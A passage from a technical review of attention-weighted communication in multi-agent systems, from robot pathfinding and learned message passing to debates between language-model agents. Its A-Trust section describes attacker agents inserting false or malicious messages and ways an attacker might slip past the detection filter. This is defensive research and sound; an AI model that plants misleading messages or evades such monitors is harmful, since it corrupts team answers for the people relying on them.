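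This is the biggest jump in team size of any system here, but each robot didn't have to weight more messages. Both grids have one robot for every 40 cells. A circle with a radius of five cells, for example, covers about 79 cells and contains about two robots, whether the team has ten members or a thousand. Each robot faces much the same choice as it did in training, so it doesn't need to spread its weights over more messages. MAGAT also did well when the experimenters raised the number of robots on a 50-by-50 grid from 10 to 60, but even with 60 robots there was only one for every 42 cells.

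### Crowding brings the problem back

In *Pairwise is Not Enough*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2026) trained an improved MAGAT with 16 to 32 agents and tested it with up to 128 in much more crowded conditions. Their hardest map was a 16-by-23 warehouse with obstacles in 43% of the cells. On this map, 128 agents occupied about 60% of the free cells, and MAGAT's success rate was 2.3%.

To measure the thinning directly, they built a small scene in which agent 0 needs to watch agent 2, and perhaps agent 1, because their paths cross its own. They then added agents to a group that wouldn't get in agent 0's way. As that group grew from one agent to five, its share of agent 0's attention rose from 0.16 to 0.51, while agent 2's share fell from 0.19 to 0.14. The softmax formula predicts similar shares, 0.48 for the group and 0.12 for agent 2, if the four new agents have the same score as the group's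 first member. Agent 2 already had less weight than agent 1 before the group grew, so thinning wasn't the only fault.

Their own system, HMAGAT, weights messages in two stages. It divides the map into overlapping regions and groups the agents within range by region. One softmax weights the agents inside each region and combines them into a single vector, and a second softmax weights the regions. Adding agents to an irrelevant region therefore mostly lowers the weights of other agents in that region. Suppose 100 agents are split evenly among ten regions, the useful agent scores 4 higher than the others in its region, and its region scores 4 higher than the other regions. The useful agent's total weight is then 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, compared with 0.36 for the same lead in a single softmax over all 100.

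In the small scene, agent 2's share under this scheme rose from 0.49 with four agents to 0.56 with eight. In the crowded warehouse, replacing only MAGAT's attention layers with two-stage attention raised the success rate from 2.3% to 39.8%. The full HMAGAT, with further training and other additions, reached 89.1%.

The two-stage design may also help because the vector for a region can express how several agents affect each other, such as when one agent blocks a second that needs to move out of a third's way. Jain and colleagues credit both effects, but the warehouse result doesn't show how much each contributes. The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. Success rose from 66.4% to 75.0% in a dense map of rooms and from 72.7% to 75.8% in a dense maze. With 128 test cases per map, the second difference could easily be chance.

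A central search algorithm, lacam3, solved every case in these tests within 30 seconds. Learned policies let each agent decide for itself, but conventional search remains hard to beat where one computer can see the whole map. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) combines the two by using an improved MAGAT to suggest moves to a search algorithm, and adds a mechanism that detects deadlocks.

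### ExpoComm doubles the distance

Limiting communication to neighbours works when the important information is nearby. In other tasks, an agent may need information from distant teammates, or the agents may have no positions at all. Li and colleagues designed ExpoComm to spread information through the whole team with few messages, without agents having to learn whom to contact.

ExpoComm puts the agents in a random order around a ring. Each agent sends to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead, up to a distance of N − 1, where N is the number of agents. In a team of 100, the largest distance is 64, so each agent has seven peers (a communication budget K of 7) and the team uses 700 links. The paper's size formula gives 600 because it leaves out one peer per agent. In the one-peer version, each agent sends to only one of these peers per step, taking them in turn, so K is 1 and the team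 uses 100 links.

News can reach everyone in seven steps, even if each agent contacts only one peer at a time. If agent 0 sees something important, it tells agent 1 in the first step. In the second, agents 0 and 1 tell agents 2 and 3, and in the third, these four tell agents 4 to 7. The number of informed agents doubles with each step, so by the seventh it would reach 128, more than the whole team. Many messages arrive sooner if all seven peers are available at once. For example, a message from agent 0 can reach agent 77 in four steps, by moving 64, 8, 4 and then 1 places.

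The drawback is that news may arrive several steps late and only as part of a summary. Agents combine what they receive with what they already know and pass on the result, so a receiver can't pick out one distant sender and weight its original message. To make the summaries useful, ExpoComm adds a second training task. Where the simulator provides a compact description of the whole environment, the task is to predict that description from each agent's message. Otherwise, training makes different agents' messages similar at the same step and different at widely separated steps. Zhang and colleagues used training terms with the opposite aim, to stop agents from sending similar messages. Similar messages are redundant when each should report something new, but ExpoComm encourages them because each should summarise the whole situation.

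The version with seven peers combines its messages with attention, while the one-peer version uses a recurrent unit because only one message arrives at a time. Since attention is only ever applied to a handful of messages, one that scores 4 points above the rest still gets nearly 90% of the weight.

### ExpoComm's results with 50 and 100 agents

Li and colleagues tested ExpoComm on two MAgent games with teams of 20 to 64, where it generally did better than CommFormer, agents that didn't communicate, and agents that used TarMAC's attention on their nearest neighbours. The comparison with TarMAC doesn't show how much the choice of links helped, because ExpoComm also had its extra training task and a memory for messages. Removing either made ExpoComm worse.

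A fairer control replaces ExpoComm's pattern of links with random links and keeps everything else the same. It was also tested on the infrastructure benchmark, the only one with 100 agents. There, each agent looks after one component of a structure and decides at every step whether to inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The score is the percentage by which the team improves on rules written by experts, so a negative score means the team did worse than the rules. The table shows means and standard deviations over five training runs. "Many links" means six per agent in a team of 50 and seven in a team of 100.

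| Task and team size | No communication | Random, one link | Random, many links | ExpoComm, one peer | ExpoComm, many peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent wear, 50 | 26.4 ± 3.4 | 24.9 ± 3.8 | 26.6 ± 2.0 | 27.3 ± 2.3 | 28.3 ± 2.5 |
| Correlated wear, 50 | 24.8 ± 4.2 | 34.6 ± 9.7 | 34.8 ± 5.1 | 43.8 ± 6.3 | 40.0 ± 3.2 |
| Wind farm, 50 | 62.5 ± 3.5 | 63.0 ± 3.0 | 61.7 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 0.5 |
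| Independent wear, 100 | 12.9 ± 6.9 | 21.9 ± 6.0 | 18.4 ± 12.9 | 27.3 ± 13.3 | 27.8 ± 5.7 |
| Correlated wear, 100 | −40.2 ± 96.4 | −65.1 ± 65.1 | 9.8 ± 32.3 | 19.2 ± 23.9 | 17.3 ± 22.7 |
| Wind farm, 100 | 65.6 ± 0.5 | 66.7 ± 0.5 | 65.9 ± 0.9 | 65.3 ± 1.3 | 66.2 ± 0.4 |

Communication helped most clearly with 50 agents and correlated wear, where the condition of one component gives information about the others. In that setting, One-peer ExpoComm scored 19 points more than agents that didn't communicate, over five times the standard error of the difference. With 100 agents the same comparison is much less certain, because the results without communication varied widely between runs. Communication made almost no difference at the wind farm.

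The doubling pattern mattered mainly when each agent had a single link. With 100 agents and correlated wear, it beat random links by 84 points, about 2.7 standard errors. With seven links per agent, the gap was 7 points, well within random variation. That makes sense because information also spreads quickly through a random graph with seven links per agent.

Li and colleagues report that the one-peer version did best in most scenarios across the two benchmarks. On the infrastructure tasks alone, the version with more peers and attention had the higher mean in four of six cases, but always by less than one point. A team of 100 can evidently do about as well with a recurrent unit and 100 messages as with attention and 700 messages.

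Averaging messages, as CommNet does, worked badly at this size. With 100 agents, CommNet scored 34.7 on the wind farm task, compared with 65.6 for agents that didn't communicate, and it did worse than the experts' rules in both other tasks. On one of the MAgent games, though, it was about as good as ExpoComm.

ExpoComm's fixed rule also lets a trained team grow. A new agent needs only a place in the ring, whereas CommFormer learns links between particular agents and has none for a newcomer. In a transfer test on MAgent Battle, Li and colleagues trained teams at one size and then had them play each other at a larger size without further training. ExpoComm and its random-link control both transferred better than the other methods, and ExpoComm did better than the control when each agent had one link. The scoring recorded only which of two methods won more of their 200 games, so a narrow lead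 counted as much as a large one. The control's success suggests that the extra training task or the memory, which it shares with ExpoComm, may matter more for transfer than the doubling pattern.

### SCoUT picks one recipient

SCoUT, by Vora and colleagues, also limits each agent to one message per step, but the agent learns whether to send it and to whom. With 100 agents, each sender has 99 possible recipients, and a random choice is usually poor. SCoUT narrows the search during training by sorting the agents into loose groups.

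Every ten steps, each agent's network produces a vector describing the agent's situation. The training program compares this vector with a set of learned reference vectors, one per group, and uses the Gumbel-softmax to assign the agent a share of each group. The overlap between two agents is the dot product of their shares. With two groups, an agent with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 has an overlap of 0.62 with a teammate whose shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.26 with one whose shares are 0.1 and 0.9.

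SCoUT adds the logarithm of the overlap to each possible recipient's score before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the two teammates' scores are otherwise equal, the sender is therefore 2.4 times as likely to choose the first as the second. The groups stay the same for ten steps, which gives agents time to learn whether a partnership is useful. After training, SCoUT discards the groups, and each agent chooses recipients using its own learned scores.

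SCoUT trains the decision to send a message using a credit it calculates by removing the message from the recipient's mailbox. For the choice of recipient, it takes the message's estimated usefulness to the chosen teammate and subtracts the average over all possible recipients. If the estimate is 5 for the chosen teammate and the average is 2, the choice gets a credit of 3.

In SCoUT, the recipient weights the messages in its mailbox with a simple form of attention that has no learned matrices. Its own message vector is the query, and each incoming message is both key and value. These weights only matter when a mailbox holds at least two messages, and often it holds fewer. In a team of 100 where everyone sends, the average mailbox holds one message. If senders chose at random, about 37% of mailboxes would be empty and another 37% would hold a single message, which gets a weight of one whatever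 its score. Most of the selection therefore happens when the sender chooses a recipient.

In the finished 100-a-side Battle teams, 41% of messages went to an agent with the same main group as the sender. Vora and colleagues compare this with the 10% expected if agents chose at random among ten groups. The 10% figure holds only if the groups are equal in size, and it would be higher if they were uneven.

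### A perfect score in Battle

Vora and colleagues trained SCoUT and competing methods separately at each of four team sizes in MAgent Battle. The opponents had always been trained beforehand with independent Q-learning (IDQN), in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and sends no messages. The table shows the share of games won. One version of ExpoComm switched peers over time and the other kept the same ones.

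| System | 20 a side | 64 a side | 81 a side | 100 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ExpoComm, changing peers | 0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| ExpoComm, fixed peers | 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| IDQN, no communication | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CommFormer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 100 agents a side, SCoUT's win rate is 3.6 percentage points higher than that of the better version of ExpoComm. This is a difference of less than one game in 20, and the experimenters used 20 random seeds to evaluate each policy. The two differ more clearly on other measures. SCoUT eliminated 99% of the enemy on average, compared with 75% for ExpoComm. SCoUT also destroyed half the enemy army in 31 steps, while ExpoComm took 101 steps in the games where it destroyed half.

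The baselines' scores raise doubts about the rest of the table. IDQN played opponents trained by the same method, so a properly trained IDQN team should win about half its games. It won none at any size, and at three of the four sizes it eliminated nobody. Agents receive a small penalty for attacking in this game, and these agents may have learned not to fight. CommFormer eliminated nobody at any size. Its runs with 81 and 100 agents stopped early, so those zeros are weak evidence of what a fully trained team could do. But it also scored zero at 20 and 64 a side, where Vora and colleagues report no such interruption.

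ExpoComm's results support the same conclusion. It lost every game with 20 agents a side and won 95% with 64. If large teams were its problem, we would expect the reverse. The setup also differed from that of ExpoComm's own experiments. With 64 agents a side, Li and colleagues used a 70-by-70 map and five million training steps. Vora and colleagues used a 40-by-40 map, about a third of the area, and four million steps. The same learning settings may not suit both setups.

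SCoUT and ExpoComm also use different learning algorithms. SCoUT uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly in small steps, while ExpoComm's MAgent version builds on IDQN. The experiment doesn't include a PPO team without messages. If such a team also won every game, communication would not explain SCoUT's perfect score. The Battle results therefore show that a communicating team of 100 can learn to win reliably, but not how much the messages contribute.

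### Removing parts of SCoUT

Tests on a second game, Pursuit, give better evidence about SCoUT's design because they compare versions of the same system. Pursuers catch an evader by occupying all the free cells next to it, which takes four pursuers in the open, three at a wall and two in a corner. The evaders move at random, and there are two for every five pursuers. The table shows the average share of evaders caught in 500 steps.

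| System | 20 pursuers | 40 pursuers | 60 pursuers | 80 pursuers | 100 pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 94% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Without credit from removing messages | 72% | 18% | 28% | 29% | 58% |
| Without groups | 57% | 10% | 14% | 37% | 41% |
| ExpoComm, changing peers | 86% | 58% | 62% | 72% | 69% |

With 100 pursuers, the standard deviations are 5 points for the full system, 26 without message-removal credit and 10 without groups. They measure variation between evaluation games, not how much the results would change if the experimenters trained each system again. Still, the full system did best at every size, and the gaps are large.

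Message-removal credit replaces a general estimate of how well things went with an estimate for the particular message. This should matter more in larger teams, where the general estimate depends on more events unrelated to the message. The results only partly fit that explanation. Without the credit, the catch rate fell from 72% with 20 pursuers to 18% with 40, but rose to 58% with 100. More crowded maps may have helped the bigger teams gather around an evader, since there were 80 cells per pursuer in the smallest game and 36 in the largest.

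The result without groups is harder to interpret because removing the groups also removes the critic that depends on them. The fall from 88% to 41% could come from worse choices of recipient, a worse critic or both. Testing a version that kept the group critic but chose recipients without using the groups would separate the two effects.

With 100 pursuers, both reduced versions did worse than ExpoComm, which uses a fixed rule instead of learning whom to contact. In a large team, learning to choose recipients seems to help only when the training signal is good enough, and a fixed rule works better otherwise.

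Agents trained with SCoUT can't easily be moved to a larger team. Their network has one output for every possible recipient, so an agent trained in a team of 64 has no output for a 65th member. Vora and colleagues trained a new team for each size. The number of groups also needs to suit the team. They tested four different numbers of groups in Battle with 64 agents a side, and eight groups worked best while four worked worst.

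### SCALE-COMM sends nothing after training

If every message adds to the traffic and takes weight from the others, a more radical solution is to send none. The agents in *SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) pass no explicit messages at run time, although the paper describes the system as a communication method. Each agent encodes its own observation as a vector, which the paper calls a message. Training makes agents in similar situations produce similar vectors and encourages vectors that predict what the agent will encounter next. The vectors also cluster around shared reference points, which could come to stand for events such as "aisle blocked".

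SCALE-COMM uses queries, keys and softmax weights, but each agent applies them to a list of delivery tasks it might take on, not to messages from teammates. The number of teammates therefore has no effect on the weights, and agents send no messages, however large the team. Agents with a shared way of describing situations may behave more predictably, but if only one robot has seen that an aisle is blocked, the others can't learn it from that robot.

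In a simulated warehouse, robots using SCALE-COMM made 37.2 deliveries per episode, compared with 35.1 to 35.3 for robots that learned their encodings by three standard methods. The standard deviations ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 deliveries. SCALE-COMM's running time was on average 77% longer than that of the other methods. The warehouse had only three robots, too few to tell whether the method would help a large team.

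## Do language-model agents gain from weighting each other's messages?

The agents described so far started as untrained networks and learned to exchange numbers. Many newer teams consist of language models that write to each other in ordinary text, usually without further training. After each round, a program adds the other agents' messages to each agent's prompt, and its transformer processes them.

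In each layer, a language model's transformer already weights all earlier tokens (words or parts of words), much as a TarMAC agent weights messages. But in TarMAC, the sender computes the key for its message and learns to do so from the team's reward. With language models, the receiving model computes the keys and values from the sender's words, using matrices that its developers trained on general text and usually not on the team's reward. Because the model weights tokens rather than whole messages, a message's length also affects its total weight. If all tokens score equally, a 900-token message gets nine times the weight of a 100-token message.

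### The cost of reading everyone

If each of N agents writes 500 tokens and reads every message, the team reads 500N² tokens per round. Each agent's computation grows too, because every token attends to all the tokens before it. In a text of L tokens, every attention head in every layer scores about L²/2 pairs of tokens.

| Agents | Tokens per reader | Tokens read by the team | Pairs scored by the team, per head and layer |
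|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5 million | 125 billion |

With five times as many agents, there are therefore 125 times as many pairs to score. Weighting the messages is a large part of the arithmetic here, though it was a small part in a TarMAC team of 100. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, uses roughly 8 billion multiplications per token outside attention. It has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head uses vectors of 128 numbers, so scoring and weighting one pair takes 2 × 128 × 32 × 32 = 262,144 multiplications. In a text of 50,000 tokens, the average token is paired with 25,000 earlier ones, which adds another 6.6 billion multiplications per token.

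Caching avoids some of this work by storing the keys and values of text the model has already processed. These depend on all the text before them, so a cache is reusable only where two inputs begin with identical text. If 100 copies of one model run on the same machine and all their prompts start with the same 50,000-token transcript, the machine can process the transcript once instead of 100 times. If each prompt opens with the agent's role or its own last answer, the cache can't be reused past the first word that differs. New tokens must still attend to the cached ones, so an agent that writes 500 tokens after reading 50,000 scores 25 million pairs per head and layer.

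Text also accumulates from round to round. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) measured 59,200 tokens by the fifth round of a debate, more than the model could accept as input. Its method, which compresses the history with a vision encoder, used 92% fewer tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) lists pruning links, compressing messages and reusing caches among the ways to reduce this overhead.

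### Whom a model heeds without help

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how strongly a message influences its reader in debates between three copies of the same model. For readers who disagreed with a peer, they calculated the log odds that the reader picks the peer's answer over its own earlier one.

One test changed only the description of a peer and kept its argument the same. Changing the peer's track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model followed the peer by about 1.8 in Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Calling the peer a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama but multiplied the odds by 2.2 in Gemma. So these models give more weight to a source described as reliable. However, an agent that writes its own introduction could claim a strong record, just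 as a TarMAC sender can choose a key that attracts attention.

The models also favoured their own answers, regardless of merit. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the model's own previous answer, the odds of the model favouring it rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested whether teams give enough weight to a member who knows more. In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one agent had the coast guard's expert reasoning. The team's error was 56% higher than the expert's when the prompt didn't name the expert, and 59% higher when it did. The agents, copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own.

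Naming the expert worked better on five question-answering benchmarks, where the teams combined stronger and weaker models. Teams answered 304 of 500 questions correctly without the hint and 340 with it. The largest loss, 41.1%, was for teams that were not told who the expert was, although the paper's abstract says it occurred "even when explicitly told who the expert is". With the hint, the loss on the same benchmark was 24%. The experimenters named an agent that had answered the question correctly whenever there was one, so real teams would not have this hint. They also optimised the prompts that named the expert, which may explain part of the gain.

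### Turning attention towards confident agents

An experimenter who can edit the model's code can change the attention weights directly. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, did this in debates between three agents. After each round, they estimated each agent's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its own words. In the next round, they divided the attention on each agent's tokens by that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled the results so that the total weight on the messages stayed the same.

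Suppose an agent gives 0.2 of its attention to each of three messages, whose senders have uncertainties of 0.5, 1 and 1. Dividing each message's attention by its sender's uncertainty gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and rescaling to the original total of 0.6 gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this method discounts unreliable messages when they arrive instead of only at the final vote.

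| Model | Ordinary debate | Attention scaled by estimated uncertainty | Attention scaled by the answer key | Answer key expressed as confidence scores in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 55% | 67% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 64% | 72% | 67% |

The last two columns use a perfect measure, which gives correct agents high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. With this measure, changing the weights can help a great deal, and more than putting the same information in words. Knowing which agents to trust is difficult, though, and the real uncertainty measure rated a correct answer as less uncertain than a wrong one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) puts uncertainty scores in the prompt and keeps a diverse subset of the messages.

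### AGENT-RADAR selects sentences

Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, select what to emphasise by relevance instead of confidence. Their system, AGENT-RADAR, leaves the whole transcript in the prompt and scores each sentence s in it:

score = 0.92^(d − 1) × 0.92^a × cos(s, q).

Here d is the number of links between the sentence's author and the reader, and a is the message's age in rounds, with 0 for the latest. A separate small model turns the sentence and the reader's current question q into vectors, and the cosine measures how similar they are. AGENT-RADAR emphasises every sentence that scores at least 0.65, along with the question itself. A recent sentence with a similarity of 0.75 scores 0.75 if it comes from a direct neighbour, 0.69 from two links away and 0.63 from three, which is below the threshold.

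The default version uses a tool called Selective Prompt Anchoring, which compares the model's scores for the next token with and without the selected text and magnifies the difference. Despite the paper's title, this version doesn't change attention weights.

The main tests ran five agents on Qwen3-4B for two rounds. Three of the benchmarks consist of questions that require facts from several documents, MATH-500 consists of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. The baselines were Compaction, which summarises the history; AgentPrune, which removes links; and AgentDropout, which removes agents or links.

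| System | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.1 | 71.1 | 35.5 | 80.6 | 60.2 |
| Team without steering (GPTSwarm) | 72.6 | 73.5 | 26.9 | 81.8 | 64.2 |
| Compaction | 74.3 | 73.3 | 34.4 | 83.6 | 56.4 |
| AgentPrune | 75.3 | 73.0 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 63.6 |
| AgentDropout | 73.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 82.6 | 67.4 |
| Team with AGENT-RADAR | 80.8 | 80.8 | 39.7 | 88.8 | 69.4 |

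AGENT-RADAR raised the team's score by 5 to 13 points. In two other frameworks, the average gains were about 5 points with AutoGen and about 3 with a standard debate. Gains were also smaller with a bigger model. In debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, the MATH-500 score rose from 86.8% to 88.2%, a difference of seven problems out of 500 that could be due to chance.

The emphasis itself seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues only appended the selected sentences to the prompt, the agents scored 4 to 7 points lower on the three benchmarks checked. But AGENT-RADAR always emphasises the question too, and no version was tested that emphasised only the question, so some of the gain may come from keeping agents on task rather than from weighting their teammates' messages.

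The tests of the score's individual parts are hard to interpret. In a two-round run, every earlier message an agent reads in round 2 comes from round 1, so by the formula its age factor is 1. The factor could make a difference only if the final answer counts as a third step. Yet removing it lowered the MuSiQue result by 6.9 points. Either the program measures age differently or results vary widely between runs, and the tables give no error margins. The experimenters also tuned the 0.92 and the 0.65 on MuSiQue, so that result is the least independent of the five.

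A separate test replaced the default tool with PASTA, which does reweight attention heads. Scores for a team of Llama models rose by 3 to 5 points, from low starting values between 10% and 26%. Reweighting attention may not affect all of a message's influence in newer designs. In Qwen3.5-9B, 24 of the 32 layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary instead of attending to it. When Batra and colleagues blocked all attention to disagreeing peers' messages, they removed only 80% of the messages' influence in this model, but all of it in Llama and Gemma.

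Steering doesn't save tokens, because the agents still read everything. It also lengthened the average task from 969 seconds to 1,197.

### Reading less

Agents can also use a model's attention to choose which parts of a message to keep. *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) prompts each agent to look for points where the others disagree with it. The method records how strongly the words of that prompt attend to each token in the others' messages, keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, and extends each selection to a complete clause or sentence. Agents that are confident in their first answer skip the debate.

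With three Llama-3.1-8B agents on MMLU-Pro, an ordinary debate reached 39.5% accuracy. Using attention to shorten the messages raised this to 41.7% with 27% fewer tokens. Also letting confident agents leave early raised it to 46.8% with 47% fewer tokens than the ordinary debate, so most of the accuracy gain came from early exit rather than from selecting text by attention. Without the step that expands the selected text into complete clauses, the full system scored 34.5%, less than a single agent, so receiving fragments of messages can be worse than receiving no messages. The receiving agent also has to process the full messages once before it can shorten them.

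If a link is pruned, the receiving agent doesn't have to read the message even once. *SafeSieve* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model's judgement of which links look useful and gradually relies more on the team's results. It used 12.4% to 27.8% fewer tokens and averaged 94.0% accuracy on benchmarks that included arithmetic and programming. In the AGENT-RADAR tests, AgentPrune scored within about a point of the unpruned team on three benchmarks and beat it on the other two. AgentDropout beat the unpruned team on all five. Sending fewer messages didn't make the team faster, though. AgentDropout took 1,382 seconds per task because it also had to work out what to remove.

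The effect of removing links between agents depends on which links are removed. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, randomly removed between 5% and 80% of the links from teams designed by another program, G-Designer. Most random cuts lowered accuracy on a knowledge test and a programming test. A few left it unchanged or raised it, but with ten random cuts at each of 16 levels, some would do so by chance.

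E2-Explainer removes one link at a time, runs the team again and records how much the result suffers. It also checks whether the team's answers become less consistent over five runs. A graph with ten links needs 55 runs per question, so E2-Explainer trains a network to predict which links to keep in new teams. SCoUT also credits messages by the effect of removing them, but it uses a critic to estimate that effect instead of repeated runs. Testing links one by one can undervalue messages that overlap. If two agents send the same vital fact, removing either link alone changes nothing, so both may look expendable.

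### Attention as a sign of trust

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that uses attention to detect untrustworthy messages. It relies on the finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave more attention to untrustworthy messages than to sound ones, possibly because it was detecting a conflict or an error. It would therefore be a mistake to read a high weight as a sign of trust.

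For each message, A-Trust measures how strongly the last token attends to the message's tokens and averages this over the layers, which gives 32 numbers, one per head position. Six simple classifiers, which He and colleagues trained on more than 20,000 labelled messages, then use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks the message if any estimate exceeds its threshold. Length is a possible confounder, since a longer message spreads the same attention over more tokens. A test with messages of equal length would rule this out.

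The experiments tested A-Trust on four agents in a chain, four fully connected agents, and a tree of two parents with two children each. A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages under four kinds of attack, while asking a model to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68%. In unattacked runs that ended in a correct answer, A-Trust flagged 7% to 10% of messages. On physics questions with four fully connected agents, an attack that inserted errors raised the team's error rate from 39.6% to 74.5%, and A-Trust lowered it to 49.1%. A-Trust also worked when GPT-4o wrote the messages and the smaller Llama model judged them.

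When there is no attack, the filter raises the error rate by 3.0 points on those physics questions and by 4.1 points on programming tasks. These figures come from the paper's own table, although the paper reports an accuracy loss below 2%.

The method is weakest on factual errors. Its classifier for them caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of the others. If a quarter of all messages were false, more than half of those it flagged would be factually correct. He et al. therefore send uncertain cases to a second model with access to web search. Receivers in trained teams had a similar problem, as they often couldn't check a message because only the sender had seen the facts.

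A-Trust can also remove an agent if it flags more than 80% of that agent's messages over 20 questions. In tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agents, but an attacker who lies half the time might stay below the limit. He et al. argue that attackers couldn't adapt because they wouldn't see the trust scores. They didn't test this, and in trained teams, a retrained attacker did get past a filter.

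### What carries over from trained teams

Extra messages can distract agents from useful ones in both kinds of team. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two agents to eight. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) found that accuracy on three benchmarks peaked within a narrow range of team sizes, and that agents with seemingly irrelevant skills lowered it. Steering delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. On MuSiQue, ordinary debate did best with four agents and AGENT-RADAR with five.

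Copies of one model that read each other's answers can also come to make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues used the correlation ρ between agents' errors to calculate how many independent voters a team is equivalent to, which for three agents is 3/(1 + 2ρ). After twelve rounds of debate on questions they had initially disagreed on, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. If every message repeats the same mistake, no set of weights can recover the right answer. Shared errors would also weaken defences that rely on a majority of sound messages.

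None of these attention experiments tested TarMAC's main idea, which is to learn the message weights from the team's reward. DebUnc, AGENT-RADAR and A-Trust all leave the language model's parameters unchanged. None of them compared the model's natural attention with equal attention to every message, so we don't know whether a language model weights its teammates' messages better than a simple average would. Their teams mostly had three to six members, far fewer than the hundred agents in SCoUT and ExpoComm. They also ran their interventions on open models, because reading or editing attention requires access to a model's internals, which public interfaces to closed models don't provide.
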